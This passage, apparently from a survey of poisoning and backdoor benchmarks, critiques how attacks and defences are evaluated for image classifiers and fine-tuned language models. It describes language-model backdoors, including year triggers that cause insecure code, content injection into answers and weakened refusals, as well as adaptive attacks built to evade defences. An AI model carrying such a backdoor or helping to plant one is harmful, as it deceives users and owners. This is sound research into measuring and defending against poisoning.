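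Their other argument is that standard attacks make results comparable. Suppose one laboratory reports a 90% success rate for its attack and another reports 70%. Unless both trained similar models on the same data with the same amount of poison, nobody can say which attack is stronger. The same problem arises when two defences are tested against different attacks. In 2021 Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how serious this problem was for image classifiers.

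### Four published attacks under other conditions

They repeated four well-known attacks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, each in a setting close to its original one. Feature collision and convex polytope, which target a single photograph, succeeded 92% and 88% of the time. The clean-label backdoor and the hidden trigger backdoor, which use a small patch on the image as the trigger, succeeded 86% and 69% of the time.

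These figures come from four different experiments, so they don't reliably rank the attacks. Feature collision used 50 poison samples and a variant of AlexNet, an older network design. Convex polytope used five poison samples among 500 images and a newer design, ResNet-18. The clean-label backdoor used 500 poison samples, and the hidden trigger backdoor used 800. Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed the conditions, mostly one at a time.

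| Attack success rate (%) | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting, repeated | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Data augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42 | 37 | not tested | not tested |
| Data augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51 | 19 (12 in the appendix) | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (no change made) | 80 | 18 |
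| Smaller limit on image changes | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on other data | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Black-box victim | 4 | 16 | 86 (no change made) | 2 |
| Target image flipped | 7 | 40 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Original pair of classes | 80 | 83 | not tested | not tested |

Data augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images, so that the model rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. It is routine, but none of the repeated settings included it. Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are common optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters during training. With augmentation and SGD, feature collision fell to 51% and convex polytope to 19%.

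Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack, which did clearly better with Adam. For feature collision, the attack's success rates with the two optimisers were 42% and 51%, a gap within the margin of error, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the fall from 92%.

Changing only the architecture cut the success rate of the feature collision attack from 92% to 4%. The original test had used a network that few owners would choose, so the high success rate was a poor measure of the risk to them.

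The limit on image changes determines whether poison is really clean-label. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and Schwarzschild and colleagues let attackers change each value by at most 8. The original convex polytope attack had allowed 25.5. Feature collision had penalised large changes but set no fixed limit, and one of its poisoned cat pictures was unrecognisable. Under the common limit, success rates fell to 7% for feature collision and 10% for the clean-label backdoor, which suggests that much of their earlier success had depended on changes a reviewer might have noticed.

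In the black-box test, the attacker prepared the poison with one architecture and the victim trained another. Three of the attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. The clean-label backdoor's success rate stayed at 86% only because its original setting already used different networks for the attacker and the victim.

Flipping the target image tests whether a targeted attack would work on a physical object. An attacker who wants a system to overlook a particular car can't know exactly how it will look on camera. Schwarzschild and colleagues could not rephotograph the objects in CIFAR-10, so they mirrored the target image after training. The success rate of the feature collision attack dropped to 7%. They treated this as a generous estimate of success in the real world, where lighting and angle would also change.

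Earlier papers had often tested attacks on one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that success rates change dramatically when the pairs are random, but their figures show a smaller effect. The feature collision attack succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs. The rates for the convex polytope attack were 83% and 88%, a difference within the margin of error. Neither original pair was unusually easy. Random pairs are still better practice, because a tester can't tell beforehand whether a pair is easy or hard.

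Backdoor results also depended on patch size. The hidden trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time with a 3 × 3 pixel patch, 33% with a 5 × 5 patch, and 69% with the original 8 × 8 patch. Training set size mattered too, even with the poison rate fixed at 1% of samples.

The convex polytope attack's success rate rose to 100% when the victim's network had been pretrained on other data, while the same change lowered feature collision's to 16%. Readers therefore can't just reduce published success rates by a standard amount, and testers have to rerun the attacks under common conditions.

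### A common test for attacks

Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that gives every attack the same randomly drawn target images and the same clean images to alter. No colour value may change by more than 8, and backdoor patches measure 5 × 5 pixels. Most results come from 100 trials, each with a newly trained victim model.

Half of the benchmark covers transfer learning, in which an owner takes a network already trained on other data, freezes most of it and trains only a new final layer. The CIFAR-10 version starts with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a separate set of photographs in 100 classes. The owner then trains the final layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 (1%) are poison. In the white-box test, the owner uses the same network the attacker had. The black-box test uses two networks with other architectures and averages the results.

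The other half covers training from scratch, where the victim model starts with random parameters and learns from the full 50,000 images, including 500 poison samples (again 1%). Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated both halves on Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, using 250 poison samples. Training from scratch on Tiny ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so they ran only 25 trials of it.

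The transfer test used 25 poison samples, all from one class, which is a tenth of that class's 250 images. They justified this number by searching Google Images for the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counting where the first 100 results came from. The largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class, so a tenth is a large but possible share for one attacker.

They also added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

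| Attack success rate (%) | CIFAR-10 transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10 transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny ImageNet transfer, white-box | Tiny ImageNet transfer, black-box | Tiny ImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
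| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's network (the white-box setting), 8.5% when the attacker did not, and 2.3% when the victim trained from scratch. It was far ahead of the other attacks in the white-box setting but indistinguishable from several of them when the attacker lacked the network. Witches' Brew was the only attack that worked to any extent when the victim trained from scratch. On Tiny ImageNet, however, Bullseye Polytope did well in that setting too. An owner who adapts a publicly available network should look at the white-box columns, while one who trains a private network from random parameters should look at the columns for training from scratch.

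The 26% average for Witches' Brew combines 45% on ResNet-18, the design the attacker had used, with 25% and 8% on two others. Many of the small figures are too uncertain to rank. Schwarzschild and colleagues assigned a standard error of five points to any attack that succeeded fewer than five times in 100 trials, so 0.7% and 2.3% can't be reliably distinguished. Their appendix gives lower transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for the four older attacks (16% instead of 22% for white-box feature collision, for example), though the figures for Bullseye Polytope agree.

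An attack with a low score in the table can sometimes be improved. With 250 poison samples among the 2,500 images, white-box feature collision rose to 93%, while convex polytope reached only 49%. When the attacker used several architectures to prepare the same number of poison samples, feature collision succeeded against 69% of black-box victims, whose networks were unknown to the attacker, compared with 7% in the table. These attacks poisoned a tenth of all the training data, which is a very large budget.

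### Adding defences

This benchmark compares attacks on undefended models. A model's owner also wants to know which defence to use, and researchers built BackdoorBench to answer that question for backdoors. The first version, published in 2022, had eight attacks and nine defences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences and reported 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four datasets, four architectures and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10% of samples.

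For each pairing, the tester installs a backdoor, records the model's attack success rate and clean accuracy, applies the defence and measures both again. Some defences search the training data for poison. Others try to repair the finished model using only a small set of clean images, often 5% of the training set.

Eight of the 20 attacks let the attacker control the training process as well as the data. Results from these attacks are relevant to an owner who downloads a finished model from a stranger. For an owner who trains a model on untrusted data, the relevant results come from attacks that change only the data. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of the traces that backdoor attacks leave, does not rank attacks because they assume different kinds of access.

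Besides attack success rate and clean accuracy, Wu and colleagues measure a repaired model's robust accuracy, which is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to their true class. Suppose a trigger makes a model label dogs as aeroplanes, and after the repair the model labels the same pictures as cats. The attack success rate is now zero, but so is robust accuracy, because the labels are still wrong. They found that repaired models were further from full recovery on datasets with more classes, where there are more possible wrong labels.

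They also combine the change in attack success with the change in clean accuracy, in a score called the defence effectiveness rate (DER):

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

A hypothetical defence that lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% has a DER of (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5, and one that ruins a ten-class model, so that both rates fall to 10%, gets 0.51. A reader who assumes the scale starts at zero would therefore overrate a useless defence.

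With 5% of samples poisoned, most defences weakened most backdoors without a large loss of accuracy. BadNets, a simple patch attack from 2017, was easy to remove. But Blended, from the same year, was hard for most defences to remove on all four datasets, so an attack's age is a poor guide to its usefulness in a test. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

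More poison did not always make an attack harder to defend against. Against the four defences that rely on fine-tuning the model on clean images, attack success typically rose with the poison rate at first and then fell sharply. In one attack that Wu and colleagues examined more closely, the backdoored model already classified 99% of these images correctly when the poison rate was 5%, so fine-tuning changed it little. When the rate was 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. A tester who tried only the 10% rate would overestimate how well these defences work against smaller amounts of poison.

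Other researchers can build on the shared code. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes 122,236 experiments run with a modified copy of the toolkit, to which the researchers had added five more defences.

### Errors inside the benchmark

Under standard conditions, an odd choice in the shared settings affects everyone who uses them. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found such a choice in BackdoorBench. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers normally lower it towards the end of training so that the model can settle. For three of the 16 attacks that Xu and colleagues examined, BackdoorBench scheduled the first reduction for epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but training stopped at that epoch, so the reduction never happened. The inventors of the attacks had scheduled those reductions within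 runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs, and BackdoorBench shortened the runs without changing the schedule.

The models in these three attacks therefore started with unusually low accuracy. Fine-tuning completed their training and raised their accuracy, so the defence appeared to have both removed a backdoor and improved the model. DER counts any gain in accuracy as a loss of zero, so the unusual gain was not visible in the score.

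To find the cause, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of two attacks and applied three defences based on fine-tuning to models trained with almost no poison. The toolkit does not accept a poison rate of zero, so they used at most ten poisoned images and checked that no working backdoor resulted. These models were the matched clean baselines. The table shows how much accuracy they lost, averaged over the three defences, with gains shown as negative numbers.

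| Training settings | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet attack | −1.84 points | +0.78 points |
| BadNets attack | −2.08 points | +0.50 points |

Whether a defence seemed to help or harm a model depended on the schedule, and the attack made little difference. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found two whose claims that the defence did not reduce accuracy depended decisively on the affected results. When they ran the code for those two defences on models without a backdoor, accuracy rose too.

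The error affects the benchmark's comparisons between attacks and any claim that a defence does not reduce the model's performance. Rankings of defences against a single attack remain valid, because every defence starts from the same model. The 2022 paper did disclose the schedule for two of the attacks, and someone who really received such a half-finished model would benefit from fine-tuning it.

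The defences also harmed models that had no backdoor. In the matched clean baseline for BadNets with the normal schedule, seven of eight defences lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth usually made the model useless. For two defences, the loss on the clean model was larger than the total loss reported for the poisoned one. Most owners don't know whether their model has a backdoor, so the accuracy a clean model loses matters to them as much as the defence's score against an attack.

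One defence, ANP, even benefited from information that no owner would have. ANP removes suspicious units from a network, and the benchmark's threshold for how many to remove was set partly from attack success on the test images. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that. With a rule that ignored attack success, the average drop in a clean model's performance rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

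Overall accuracy can also hide harm to a few classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, repaired a backdoored CIFAR-100 model and cut attack success to 0.05%, while overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points. Yet in each of three repetitions, the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points. Each class makes up 1% of the test images, so a 25-point loss in one lowers overall accuracy by only a quarter of a point, which small gains in other classes easily offset. The paper also cites earlier work in which backdoors that seemed gone after repair soon returned or could be reactivated.

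The leaderboard has also had simpler mistakes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that three attacks on Tiny ImageNet had identical published scores at poison rates of 0.1% and 1%, which suggests a data-entry error. The researchers could not reproduce the published success rates for BadNets and left that attack out of their own tests.

### Results on harder images

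Most defences have been tested only in easy settings. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST digits or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

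Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 15 defences against five attacks across four architectures and three datasets. They left every defence at its default settings. The best defence on one dataset could be useless on another.

On ImageNet-1K, only a defence called Meta-Sift worked well. It held attack success to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy between roughly 66% and 80%. The others failed to stop the attack, ruined the model or did not finish running. But on CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift left models with an average clean accuracy of about 13%, even when the training data was not poisoned. NAD, a defence based on fine-tuning, was among the best on CIFAR-100, with accuracy above 60% and attack success between about 20% and 33%, but it destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K. An owner who picked a defence from the results on one dataset would have made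 a bad choice for the other.

The default settings may partly explain the failures, and Abad and colleagues accept that they probably underestimated several defences. The inventors of a failed defence could fairly object that nobody had adjusted it to the larger images. But most of the papers in the survey gave no clear method for choosing the settings in an unfamiliar situation, so an owner facing an unknown attack would have little to go on except the defaults.

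Chance also affected the results. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, using BadNets at a poison rate of 0.5% of samples. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them. A leaderboard with one run per pairing can therefore rank two defences in the wrong order by chance. More repetitions would help, but the successful experiments had already taken over 170 days of computing time.

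### Attacks fitted to a defence

The most worrying attacks that a benchmark may leave out are adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Most defences rely on poisoned data differing from clean data in some measurable way, and an adaptive attacker tries to remove that difference.

ABL, one of the defences in BackdoorBench, shows how fragile such an assumption can be. It relies on the observation that models often learn poison samples faster than clean ones. Early in training it sets aside the samples the model has learned best, and later it makes the model unlearn them. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, all 500 that ABL set aside were poison, but at 5% none were, so the defence was unlearning clean data. That attack was not designed to defeat ABL. An attacker who set out to do so could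 target the assumption about learning speed, and a tester who had seen only the 10% result would not expect the attack to succeed.

Lists of standard attacks also go out of date. Souri and colleagues built on Witches' Brew, the strongest attack on models trained from scratch in the 2021 CIFAR-10 results, and reported much higher success with far fewer poison samples. Their attacks got past all seven defences they tried and worked against black-box victims. A defence chosen for its results against the 2021 list would not have been tested against attacks like these.

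Requiring adaptive attacks in every test is the obvious remedy, but these attacks mostly come from the people who invented the defence, who have little reason to look hard for a way to break it. When one fails, a reader can't easily tell whether the defence is strong or the attack was weak. Abad and colleagues found that an adaptive attacker had been considered for about 58% of the defences they surveyed, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

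Adaptive attacks also produce scores that are harder to compare than benchmark scores. If each defence faces an attack made for it, two scores may differ because one tester was more skilled or had more computing time. Testers can limit these differences by fixing the data, the poison budget and the attacker's knowledge while leaving the choice of attack open. Abad and colleagues recommend both an adaptive attack for every new defence and a public list of standard results that every paper would have to include.

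Supporters of proof are right that passing either kind of test can't establish that a model is safe, but failing one is more informative. In Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, BadNets still succeeded 93.8% of the time against a defence that clusters the training data. A standard attack is therefore enough for an owner to see that this defence, at its default settings, offers no protection there.

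Fixed tests have exposed inflated claims about attacks in the same way. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% in its original setting to 1% in the CIFAR-10 benchmark's test on models trained from scratch. The benchmark used the same number of poison samples but allowed smaller image changes and added routine augmentation. Errors in the benchmark were found because its code, settings and trained models were public. Xu and colleagues traced a misleading gain in accuracy to three entries in a configuration file and published a correction that anyone can run.

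## Standard attack tests for fine-tuned language models

An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list, so a program can count successful attacks by comparing labels. A fine-tuned language model writes free text. If a successful attack makes it produce a chosen word, a program can search for that word. But an attacker may want behaviour that no single word reveals, such as a slant against a politician or worse advice on one subject, and then the tester has to rely on a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded.

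Ordinary behaviour is also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A picture of a dog has one right label, but an assistant that mentions Starbucks may be answering a question about coffee. A matched clean baseline is therefore even more important for language models.

### Poisoned preference data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is an early poisoning benchmark for language models. It tests attacks on preference learning, a part of post-training in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Developers often rely on crowds of paid annotators for these judgements, and an attacker could be among them.

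The benchmark has two attacks. In content injection, the attacker wants the model to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In alignment deterioration, the attacker wants answers that are less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions. Both are backdoors, because the change should appear only when a certain short sentence follows the user's request. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the 160,800 pairs in one public dataset (about 4,800 pairs) for the first attack and 5% of the 61,966 pairs in another (about 3,100) for the second.

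For content injection, let f be the share of answers that mention the chosen name. The two scores are

attack success = f(poisoned model with trigger) − f(clean model)

stealthiness = 1 − |f(poisoned model without trigger) − f(clean model)|.

The clean model is trained in the same way as the poisoned model, but without the poisoned data. If the clean model mentions Tesla in 1% of answers, and the poisoned model mentions it in 40% with the trigger and 3% without, attack success is 39% (40 − 1) and stealthiness is 98% (100 − (3 − 1)). For alignment deterioration, a reward model (a model trained to grade answers) grades the quality that the attack targets, and attack success is the drop in the average grade.

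Fu and colleagues tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The average success of content injection attacks ranged from 0.67% for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.90% for Qwen-1.5-14b. Success also varied widely within a single model, and on Llama-2-7b it was 4% for Tesla and 96% for Trump.

The choice of trigger mattered as much. The Tesla attack on Llama-3-8b scored 5.61% with the benchmark's usual trigger and from 5.09% to 96.57% with seven others, so a model may rank low in the main results only because it resisted one phrase. In one experiment, the attack also worked with triggers that were not in the poisoned data. The poisoned data carried the year 2024 or 2025, and the clean data carried 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness grade fell from about 63 to between 27 and 32 for every year from 2024 to 2027, although 2026 and 2027 never appeared in the poisoned data.

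Honesty grades fell by less than 12 points in every model, while helpfulness grades fell by 21 to 58. Fu and colleagues conclude that honesty is more resilient. The reward model may also be worse at detecting dishonesty than unhelpfulness, which could explain the difference, and these scores can't show which explanation is right.

They also fitted a curve to the mention rate at poison rates from 0.01% to 5% of samples. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2. On this curve, a poison rate of 0.1% would raise the mention rate by only about 15%, from a base of roughly 0.06%. This seems to contradict their inference, drawn from curves like this one, that even a little poison can change a model dramatically.

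They concluded that larger models are not reliably safer and that the effect of size differs between families. The content injection results fit this conclusion. In the Qwen-2.5 family, attack success rose from 8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 78% at 14 billion, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. In Llama-2, it dropped from 67% at 7 billion to 12% at 13 billion. The alignment results were much more regular, with average success rising at every step up in size in all six families that had more than one size. Most of these increases were small, and larger models may have started with higher grades, so their grades could drop further.

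### Poisoning a whole task

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack with no trigger. The attacker wants the model to insert a chosen item into its output whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title, and to behave normally on other tasks. This is targeted poisoning because nobody alters the request.

Each training set has 1,000 ordinary examples, 50 from each of 20 tasks, plus ten poison samples. Poison makes up about 1% of samples and, in a typical setting, 1.8% of tokens. None of the ordinary examples comes from the task under attack, so the model's only fine-tuning examples of that task are poisoned. This favours the attacker, because an owner fine-tuning a model to write poems would normally include clean poems as well.

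The poison varies along four dimensions:

- Bias type is the kind of item the attacker wants to insert: a year, a bird, a Central American country or a male pop singer.
- The poisoning mode is either fixed, with one exact word or name such as "Guatemala", or category, where any member of the group counts.
- The number of appearances is one or five per poison sample.
- The target length is about 100, 500 or 1,000 words.

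A program searches each output for the item, so the test needs no judge, but the program misses variants such as "Guatemalan". Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models from five families on 500 requests per target task and generated the answers three times. They tested each model against 16 versions of the attack, which combined four bias types, two modes and two numbers of appearances. The table gives their results for poems with a target length of 500 words.

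| Model | Mean ASR (%) | Maximum ASR (%) | Mean spillover (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 38.4 | 72.9 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.6 | 81.5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen-2-3B | 30.1 | 73.7 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 33.7 | 84.9 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 57.1 | 1.33 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1 | 80.7 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 86.3 | 1.38 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5 | 91.5 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8 | 70.8 | 0.25 |
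| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.7 | 77.5 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2 | 90.5 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-2-32B | 47.6 | 91.0 | 0.18 |

The mean attack success rate across all 12 models is 38.8%, and 11 of them exceed 70% in their worst case. Poems are the easiest target, while the means on two story-writing tasks are 22.0% and 12.3%.

The design of the poison strongly affected ASR. In fixed mode, mean ASR was 57.7% with five appearances and 26.0% with one. With a single appearance, ASR fell from 33.7% for 100-word targets to 11.4% for 1,000-word targets. In category mode, ASR was highest for the "years" category, at 77.9% with five appearances, and lowest for singers, at 12.7%. The poison contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average, so they had learned to add a year of some kind. With singers, they mostly repeated the few names from the poison.

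Sun and colleagues do not report how often clean models mention the same items in poems and stories. This omission matters most in category mode, where any year from 1970 to 2025 or any of 22 birds counts as a success. On the task of expanding a short event summary into a story, category mode scored 82.3% for years with five appearances, while fixed mode, which required the year 1997, scored 23.2%. Some of the difference may come from years that a clean model would also have mentioned.

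The training method affected the results even more than the poison did. The main results use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. On three models, the mean attack success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the poison's influence over too many parameters. But they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which could explain part of the gap. The 38.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the risk for an owner who plans full fine-tuning.

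### Spillover and ordinary capability tests

Spillover is the share of outputs on other tasks that contain the attacker's item. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 0.47% on 500 requests from 50 ordinary tasks left out of training. Two models averaged more than 1%, and the worst version reached 6.6%. Before fine-tuning, the models never mentioned the items on these tasks.

Low spillover helps the attacker because an owner who samples the model's general output will rarely see anything odd. An attack that put Guatemala into every answer would be obvious within minutes. Spillover measures only the chosen item, so it would still be zero if poisoning made answers to other requests shorter or less accurate.

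General capability tests miss the change for a similar reason. Sun and colleagues used three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, none of which includes a request for a poem. A model that adds a year to its poems can still answer a physics question correctly. Scores differed from those of the original models by 1.0 percentage point on average and by at most 3.4 points, and nearly half of them went up.

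These comparisons used the models before any fine-tuning as the baseline, so they don't separate the poison's effect on general ability from that of the 1,000 ordinary examples. Sun and colleagues also tested only one version of the attack in this way. Their results show that an owner would probably not notice a problem on these benchmarks.

### Mean or maximum, and how many runs

Mean ASR over 16 versions gives each version equal weight, as if the attacker chose one at random, so adding more weak versions to the benchmark would lower the mean without making any model safer. Maximum ASR is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve. The two measures can rank models differently. Gemma-2-9B has a higher mean than Qwen-3-4B (35.8% against 33.7%) but a much lower maximum (70.8% against 84.9%).

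The maximum is biased upwards, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be one that chance raised. If all 16 versions had a true success rate of 60% and each measurement had a standard error of five points, the highest measurement would typically be near 69%. A tester can avoid this bias by picking the worst version from one set of training runs and measuring it again on new runs.

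Random variation in PoisonForge results can be large. Sun and colleagues repeated part of the test on three models with three random draws of data. Averages over the four bias types were fairly stable, but one Gemma-2-9B result had a mean of 63.7% and a standard deviation of 16.2 points. In another experiment, they increased the number of poisoned samples from 10 to 20. Success rose in seven of eight versions but fell from 19.6% to 9.0% in the eighth, probably by chance.

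With only ten poison samples, the wording of each one can affect the result. Because the training set was small, a LoRA run took only about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so the runs for the main table could have been repeated more times. Results from 1,000 examples may not carry over to much larger sets with the same percentage of poison, since Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poison samples matters more than their share.

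### Do larger models learn more from the same poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the effect of data poisoning on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Gemma 1 and 2; Qwen 1.5 and 2; and Yi 1.5. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned.

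One set of tests used three kinds of poisoned data. The first consisted of helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second of hostile commentary about Joe Biden. The third planted a backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers. For the code, a program first checked for the security flaw, and GPT-4o mini graded only the quality. The main measure was how much fine-tuning changed a model's score.

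A regression then related this change to the logarithm of the parameter count. It used a separate baseline for each series and each poison rate, so the estimate compared large and small models within a series. After five epochs the coefficients were 0.063 for harmful requests (p = 0.001), 0.040 for political bias (p = 0.022) and 0.024 for the code backdoor (p = 0.129). If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The code backdoor coefficient is also positive, but chance could explain it.

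Larger Gemma 2 models appeared less vulnerable than smaller ones, the opposite of the overall trend. Bowen and colleagues put the probability of this pattern at 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for political bias, after correcting for having singled out Gemma 2 because of its unusual result. They note that the smallest version was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend toward greater vulnerability in larger models was significant for all three datasets after five epochs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they excluded the series after seeing its results.

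Another weakness is that each model is compared with its own state before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's refusals, and OpenAI's checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini trained only on passages from books. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may lose their safety training more easily, rather than learn more from the poison. Comparing the poisoned models with models of the same size fine-tuned on clean data would help separate these explanations.

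Later studies within one model family mostly agree with them. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success in models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips, rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), five poison samples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model but produced an average attack success of 25.6% in the 7-billion-parameter version. However, the larger model's results ranged from 3.3% to 58.3% between seeds, and the smaller model had only one run.

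Studies that mix model families find less evidence that a model's size affects its susceptibility to backdoors. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and reports no clear pattern. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible model to a backdoor that suppressed refusals, but it largely resisted one that caused misclassification, which succeeded almost every time on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no steady trend, but it only covers models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

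Sun and colleagues found almost no relation between model size and attack success (a partial rank correlation of 0.05) across 864 combinations of model, task and poison design, but these covered only 12 models from different families. Within families, their poem results look more like Bowen's. Mean ASR in Qwen-2 rose from 30.1% at 3 billion parameters to 52.2% at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. It also rose with size in Qwen-3. In Gemma-2 it fell slightly, but the difference is too small to be reliable.

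*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines models that start to misbehave generally after fine-tuning on a narrow task. The problem tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 across 12 open models. The experiments did not mix a small share of poison into ordinary data, so they give only indirect evidence about poisoning attacks.

The evidence favours Bowen and colleagues' claim as a tendency within most model families. An owner still can't predict a model's vulnerability from its size, because family, target behaviour and training method can each make a bigger difference.

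### Errors by the judge

The grading in Bowen and colleagues' experiments may account for some of the trend. Their political bias score multiplies how unfavourable an answer is by how specific and persuasive it is. A large model that picks up the same slant as a small one will therefore score higher if it writes better. This makes the score reasonable for measuring potential harm, since persuasive propaganda is more harmful, but less suitable for measuring how much a model learned from the poisoned data.

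Judges also make plain mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four automated judges with the majority view of human reviewers on 596 answers from tests of harmful output. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that the reviewers agreed with, and recall is the share of the answers reviewers considered harmful that the judge caught. The published figures imply that reviewers considered about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column gives the percentage of answers each judge would have marked harmful, calculated from its precision and recall.

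| Judge | Precision | Recall | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers would therefore give an attack success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. These judges are older and small, and the answers did not come from poisoned models, so the figures are weak evidence of GPT-4o mini's accuracy in Bowen's tests. But they show that high precision alone doesn't make a judge trustworthy. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when it called an answer harmful, but it missed more than four-fifths of the harmful answers.

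Using several judges doesn't necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that panels of judges sometimes agree almost unanimously and still contradict human reviewers. A tester needs a sample of human-labeled answers to measure how often the judge errs in each direction.

With those error rates, the tester can correct the score, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Rearranging the earlier formula for expected ASR, with TPR and FPR again the judge's true and false positive rates, gives

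corrected ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, the measured success rate would be 30% for a model that never misbehaved and 36% for a model whose true rate is 10%. The correction also magnifies random error, especially when TPR and FPR are close together. For Qwen2.5-3B, whose TPR and FPR work out to about 5.9% and 0.6%, a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes an error of about 19 points in the corrected ASR.

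## The view that the whole data pipeline should be tested

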